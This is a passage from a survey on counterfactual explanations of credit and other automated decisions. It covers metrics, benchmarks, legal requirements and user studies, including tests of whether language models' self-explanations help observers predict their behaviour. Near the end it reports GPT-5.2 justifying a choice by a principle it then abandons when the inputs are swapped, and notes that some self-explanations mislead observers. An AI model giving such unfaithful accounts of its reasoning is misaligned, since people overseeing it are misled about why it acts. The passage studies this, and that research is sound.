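Real boundaries are seldom convex, and real counterfactuals are often not the nearest ones. Dissanayake and Dutta therefore also train a copy directly, using explanations for refused applicants only. Treating these counterfactuals as ordinary approved cases shifts the copy's boundary, because training tends to leave a gap between the boundary and the examples. Their loss function accounts for how close counterfactuals lie to the boundary, and their copies matched the original better than an earlier method's on four real datasets. An applicant could also benefit from such a copy, for instance by estimating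 their chances before making a credit application that might lower their credit score.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, are more concerned about applicants who lie. They propose that an organisation publish examples of past decisions but withhold those close to the boundary. Only people near the boundary can change the decision with a small lie, so the organisation only has to keep those people uncertain.

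Suppose applicants know that the income threshold for someone with $20,000 of debt lies between the highest refused income and the lowest approved income that the lender has published, and they consider every value in between equally likely. If those incomes are $50,000 and $60,000, someone who earns $52,000 and claims $57,000 raises their estimated chance of approval by 50 percentage points. If the lender withholds every example between $35,000 and $75,000, the same lie adds only 12.5 points, and a cautious applicant might decide it isn't worth the risk.

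Yan and Zhang prove that withholding more examples always reduces the temptation to misreport in an idealised linear setting, but show that it can fail to in general. Their model also treats every change of features as misreporting, but an applicant who really pays off a debt needs the same information as one who hides it, and a minimal counterfactual is the kind of example that this policy withholds. For a lender, checking the figures that applicants submit seems a better defence against lying than withholding examples, although it does not stop a competitor from copying the model.

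### Objections to counterfactuals as advice

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that such explanations are much more subjective than they look, and objected to four assumptions behind them.

Counterfactual explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. But someone who takes a better-paid job raises their income and also resets their length of employment, which may count against them. Causal recourse addresses this problem directly but incompletely. Karimi and colleagues accept that a single action can alter several features at once, but leave such actions to later work.

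The spread of incomes in a population is a poor guide to how hard it is for a particular person to earn more, so it is also questionable to assume that data can show how features compare in difficulty. Ustun and colleagues let experts adjust the difficulty assigned to each change, while Beretta argues that difficulty is subjective and offers an interactive tool with which people explore changes themselves. Beretta's approach seems better, since applicants usually know more about their own circumstances than a formula can capture.

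Barocas and colleagues also doubt that advice about one decision can ignore the rest of a person's life. Working longer hours to qualify for a loan might make someone lose a place on a training course. No method in this section solves this problem, and a lender could do so only by learning far more about its applicants. Barocas and colleagues see this as a paradox, because explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, but making them useful may require intruding on people's private lives.

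The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, that it has only two outcomes, and that going further in the recommended direction never worsens the result. Robust methods deal with some kinds of instability. But a lender that both approves loans and sets their interest rates has more than two outcomes, and an applicant who barely qualifies may get an expensive loan.

They also point out that whoever chooses the explanation has power over the person who receives it. Our lender could mention only the raise or only the debt repayment, whichever suits its business. Ustun and colleagues' method can reduce this power by listing the easiest action for each combination of features that the applicant could change to get the loan. A long list is harder to use and reveals more about the model, so the applicant's interests conflict with the lender's.

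### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to know the principal reasons. A lender can meet this requirement with a notice that says "Your debt is too high", without specifying how much lower the debt would have to be. Ustun and colleagues propose that the notice also list changes that would be enough to reverse the decision.

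European law now comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

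If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it has to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A company therefore can't refuse an explanation merely because someone might copy its model.

The judgment is about explaining a decision that has already happened. It doesn't require the different data to be achievable, or the lender to approve the same applicant a year later. "With an income of $55,000, you would have got the loan" could meet the standard even if the applicant can't realistically earn that much.

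Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but it doesn't mention counterfactuals. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including assessing people's creditworthiness, when decisions that rely on an AI system have legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

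Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, the postponement could delay its practical effect even if its own date stays the same. The GDPR gives a refused loan applicant a firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

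## Measuring the quality of the explanations

The GDPR may entitle a refused applicant to an explanation, but it provides no way to compare the quality of explanations. Researchers mostly use metrics that a program can calculate from the classifier and some data. These metrics are easy to compute and repeatable, but only an experiment with people can show whether an explanation helps them.

### The formulas

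Suppose a method has to explain n inputs. For the i-th input it returns a counterfactual xᵢ′, which should get the decision yᵢ′ from the classifier f. The method's validity is

(1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The result depends on whether n includes the inputs for which the search failed. When Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, ran a common search method on 1,625 mushrooms that a classifier had labelled edible or poisonous, it found valid counterfactuals for 755. That is a validity of 46%, but it would be 100% if n counted only the successes. Averages of the other metrics have a similar problem, because the inputs for which a search succeeds are often the easy ones.

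Proximity is a distance, for example

Σⱼ |xⱼ′ − xⱼ| / sⱼ

where j runs over the features and sⱼ is a scale, such as the feature's range or its median absolute deviation. Sparsity is the number of changed features:

Σⱼ 1[xⱼ′ ≠ xⱼ]

Some researchers measure sparsity as the number of changed features divided by the total number of features. A lower value means a sparser explanation, so "low sparsity" in a results table is usually good.

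Plausibility has two common formulas. One is the average distance from the counterfactual to the k nearest real cases r₁ to rₖ:

(1/k) × Σₘ d(x′, rₘ)

The other measure is log p(x′ | y′), where p is the density of cases with the desired decision, estimated by a second model. A plausible counterfactual has a low value on the first measure and a high value on the second.

A method is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations. One way to measure this for counterfactuals is to compare the input x with each nearby input z and take the largest value of

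d(x′, z′) / d(x, z)

Even an exact search can do badly here. In the small loan tree from earlier, an applicant with a debt of $20,000 can get approved by cutting the debt to $15,000 or by earning more than $60,000. Someone who earns $54,900 is closer to the first option, and someone who earns $55,100 is closer to the second. A $200 difference in income therefore changes the counterfactual by $10,100 (adding the differences in income and debt), a ratio of about 50.

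For a rule R that states the decision y, the formulas are

coverage = (1/n) × Σ 1[xᵢ meets R]

precision = Σ 1[xᵢ meets R and f(xᵢ) = y] / Σ 1[xᵢ meets R]

Precision is hard to measure when coverage is low. If 40 of 200 test applications meet a rule and the lender refuses 38 of them, coverage is 20% and precision is 95%. But with only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 83% to 99%.

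### Two candidates for one applicant

Suppose one method's recommendation for our refused applicant (income 4, debt 2) is to pay off $10,000 of debt. Another's is to earn $15,000 more and pay off $2,000, which leaves some room for error. To estimate plausibility, we assume that incomes are spread evenly and that debts follow a bell curve around $10,000 plus a quarter of income, with a standard deviation of $5,000.

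| Metric | Pay off $10,000 | Earn $15,000 more, pay off $2,000 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid today | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Sum of changes in dollars | 10,000 | 17,000 | First |
| Euclidean distance, features scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Second |
| Features changed | 1 | 2 | First |
| Log-density | −4.5 | −3.2 | Second |
| Score if the weight on income falls to 0.78 | −0.08 | 0.13 | Second |

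Both rows that measure proximity use ordinary distances, but a different candidate is closer in each. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing metrics that favor it.

### The CEL benchmark

Researchers also test methods on different classifiers, with different data splits and different rules about which features may change. According to Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, even CARLA, an early and widely used software library for comparing counterfactual methods, doesn't standardize these choices. Their own library does, and it includes 14 methods and 18 datasets. Thirteen of the datasets are for classification and five are for predicting a number, with between 178 and 93,888 cases each. Ten of the methods explain single inputs, two (AReS and GLOBE-CE) look for changes that work across a whole dataset, and two (GLANCE and T-CREx) do this for subgroups.

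Furman and colleagues used the same protocol for every method. They split each dataset into five parts, testing on each part in turn and training on the other four. On each training set they fitted two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and then a normalizing flow to estimate how dense the data are in each predicted class. They chose a target class and sought counterfactuals for test cases that the classifier had put in the other class. Their main metrics were validity, distance, the share of features changed and log-density.

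No method was best on every criterion. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which both use a model of the data, combined near-perfect validity with high plausibility. CADEX, an adapted adversarial attack, produced the counterfactuals closest to the original inputs, but they had lower density. DiCE changed the fewest features. SACE, which builds on real cases, produced much more distant counterfactuals than the others. Among the seven methods in the main comparison, the average running time ranged from 12 seconds for C-CHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP, the method that Liedeker and colleagues used on the mushrooms.

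The methods for groups varied more. The validity of 0.17 mentioned earlier for AReS on census incomes is from this benchmark, while GLOBE-CE and GLANCE produced valid counterfactuals almost everywhere. T-CREx produced closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE, but its success rates were very low, so its averages may mainly describe the easy cases.

For tasks that predict a number, the goal was to raise the prediction by 20% of the target's range. Wachter's method did as well as its only competitor, CEARM, and was about nine times faster. Furman and colleagues call it the clear choice. However, both methods missed the requested value by about 0.1 on average. If the targets run from 0 to 1, as the dataset descriptions suggest, that is half the requested increase.

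PPCEF's plausibility result needs the same caution as its earlier tests, because the benchmark also measures plausibility with a normalizing flow. Furman also helped develop PPCEF. The choice of measure matters, because the paper concludes that SACE fits the data best, apparently based on a different measure, one that detects outliers.

The benchmark leaves out tree ensembles and the exact methods designed for them, so it can't show how far any counterfactual is from the nearest possible one. It also doesn't test whether counterfactuals remain valid after the classifier is retrained. Furman and colleagues list robustness, fairness and users' own trade-offs as future work.

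### Choosing from a Pareto front

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that the field has no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking their validity. Many methods include particular metrics in their loss functions, and the papers that introduce these methods generally report better results on selected metrics. Some metrics conflict, and even very similar methods can recommend very different changes.

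In a 2024 paper, Stefanowski and two colleagues proposed running several good methods and choosing among their results. A program first discards every dominated counterfactual, meaning that another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The rest form the Pareto front. If it is small, the user can look at all of it. If not, the program combines the best value on each metric into an imaginary ideal candidate and picks the real candidate closest to it. In experiments on several datasets, the chosen counterfactuals were competitive with those from the best single methods.

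For the loan applicant, we can add a third candidate, earning $15,000 more with no change in debt, and use the current score as a measure of safety:

| Candidate | Scaled distance | Features changed | Log-density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off $10,000 | 0.20 | 1 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Earn $15,000 more, pay off $2,000 | 0.16 | 2 | −3.2 | 0.24 |
| Earn $15,000 more | 0.15 | 1 | −2.8 | 0 |

The third candidate dominates the first. The second stays on the Pareto front because of its higher score, but the third is closest to the ideal point because it has the best values on the other three metrics. The program would therefore recommend the raise alone.

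The method removes bad candidates without asking the applicant anything, but it can't determine which metrics to use. If we measure distance in dollars, paying off $10,000 becomes the smallest change and returns to the front. Treating all four metrics as equally important is also a judgement, and an applicant who fears a second refusal might reasonably disagree.

### Do the metrics match people's judgements?

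*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users. The rest relied on metrics, so it matters whether people find the explanations that score well good.

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether seven metrics for counterfactuals agree with people's ratings, using 167 people and 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. About 24 people rated each counterfactual on five questions, such as whether it was understandable and whether it was satisfying, and the researchers averaged these ratings. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the average rating, and the correlation was weak (0.31). The trust score compares a counterfactual's distance from real cases of other classes with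 its distance from real cases of its own class. The other six metrics, including proximity, sparsity and closeness to real cases, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

Combining metrics didn't help much in predicting the ratings. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination accounted for a third of the variation in ratings, and most prediction models did worse than guessing the average. But the study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, which is very little data for fitting such models and too little to detect moderate correlations reliably.

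Liedeker and colleagues also conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive ones for obesity. This is less certain, because 1 on their rating scale meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and it is unclear whether they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the preferences are the other way round. The overall finding holds either way, because a correlation close to zero is weak whether it is positive or negative.

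Other studies suggest that distance is an incomplete measure of an explanation's quality. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people preferred the counterfactual that proximity would select in only 64% of cases. A second study gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days. The resulting model of how people evaluate and select counterfactuals predicted their preferences 84% of the time.

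Fewer changes don't guarantee satisfaction. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed how 206 people rated explanations on overall satisfaction and seven qualities, including feasibility, fairness and trust. Complexity appeared to be independent of the rest, so more detailed explanations did not necessarily make people less satisfied.

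### Do explanations help people predict decisions?

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) separated liking from learning using a simulated system that advises people with diabetes on their insulin dose. Some participants saw rules, for instance that the system would have recommended a normal dose on a day warmer than 30 degrees. Others saw two similar past situations, one on each side of the decision boundary. A control group saw only the advice.

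In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions. People who had seen rules were better at picking out the factor that had decided the advice, and felt they understood the system better. But this feeling did not correlate with how well people predicted the advice (correlation −0.007).

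A second experiment, with 45 different people, used a system that was wrong a third of the time. Both kinds of explanation made people follow its advice more often, which is a disadvantage when a system makes this many mistakes. Neither kind significantly improved people's decisions, but with about 15 people per group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Counterfactuals may be easier to understand when they give ranges instead of single values. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 people explanations of loan refusals. Some explanations gave a single value for each feature, such as an income of $1,000, while others gave a range, such as $1,000 to $1,500. People who saw ranges did significantly better on 12 questions that tested their understanding, were more confident and felt that they understood more.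 Presenting the information as numbers, sentences or a picture made no significant difference to understanding.

A range contains more information than a point, so part of this advantage may be that people could look up more of the answers. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either type helped. Unlike in the diabetes study, people's confidence and sense of understanding predicted how well they performed.

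Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, included such a control group. They divided 236 people into four groups, which saw no explanations, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The task was to estimate house prices with the help of an AI, and each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the AI's price to be €50,000 lower. The experiment had three parts:

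- In the first, people saw the AI's price and the explanation and estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals were significantly more accurate than the control group, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The other two groups were not.
- In the second, people saw only the house and predicted the AI's price. No explanation significantly improved their predictions.
- In the third, people chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. Those with interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, but only when they could see all the features of the house.

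Röber and colleagues overstate their evidence when they say that it clearly shows the superiority of interval explanations, because the differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant. People may also have made better estimates in the first part because they relied more on the AI's price, which was on the screen, rather than because they better understood how the AI calculated it. Relying on the AI was usually sensible in this task, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

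Some experiments do find that counterfactuals improve actual understanding. VanNostrand and colleagues report that in an experiment by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals and feature importance scores improved understanding by similar amounts when the task was predicting reoffending, but counterfactuals increased only the feeling of understanding when it was identifying types of forest. VanNostrand and colleagues also report that Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found better understanding when counterfactuals about drink-driving decisions used categories instead of continuous numbers. In an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones, so a method that scores well on plausibility may teach people less.

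The Anchors study is still the most favourable evidence for rules. Its participants could decline to answer when a rule didn't apply, while those in the diabetes study had to answer every time, which may partly explain why rules helped them less.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Testing whether someone can predict a system's decisions is also a way to evaluate explanations written in ordinary language, which have no distance or sparsity to calculate. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the system will do with altered inputs. The observer makes each prediction without the explanation and then with it, and the benefit is

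gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the observer was already right 90% of the time, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

A value of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that it misled the observer.

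The normalised gain depends on the test questions. Suppose an observer knows only that the lender refused our applicant, and has to predict its decisions for applicants with the same income and debts of $5,000, $8,000, $12,000 and $15,000. Guessing "refused" every time is 50% accurate. With the explanation "a debt of $10,000 would have been enough", the observer gets all four right, so the gain is 1. If the questions keep the debt at $20,000 and vary the income, the same explanation doesn't help and the gain is 0.

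*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 language models that explained their own answers, mostly about tabular data such as patient records. The altered inputs were real cases that differed from the original in at most two features, and five other language models served as observers. The explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers.

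For the ten models with published figures, however, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

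The same test can show whether a tool for inspecting a model's internal activity explains the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools, and none helped, even after another model had spent a night optimising how to use them. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The tool that describes internal activity in sentences produced such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

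The form of an explanation makes a large difference. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations of how three small language models answered questions about a passage. Some were feature attributions, which name the sentences or words that most influenced the answer. These were either inserted into a fixed sentence or rewritten by a language model. Others were rationales the models wrote themselves. The observer, GPT-5 mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the gains in percentage points over 1,204 pairs of questions.

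| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

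The rewritten attributions did much worse than the fixed sentences, so the benefit clearly didn't come from fluent writing. When Hong and Roth gave the observer Llama's step-by-step reasoning, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points, and its predictions of the other models' answers improved by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage that helps predict any model's answer, and the rest from information specific to Llama.

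These observers were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions across 700 questions, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

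The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the second question. When it didn't, a persuasive detail could lead a participant to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models were a poor substitute for the human participants in the same study. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people had also answered, the model observer matched the participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.
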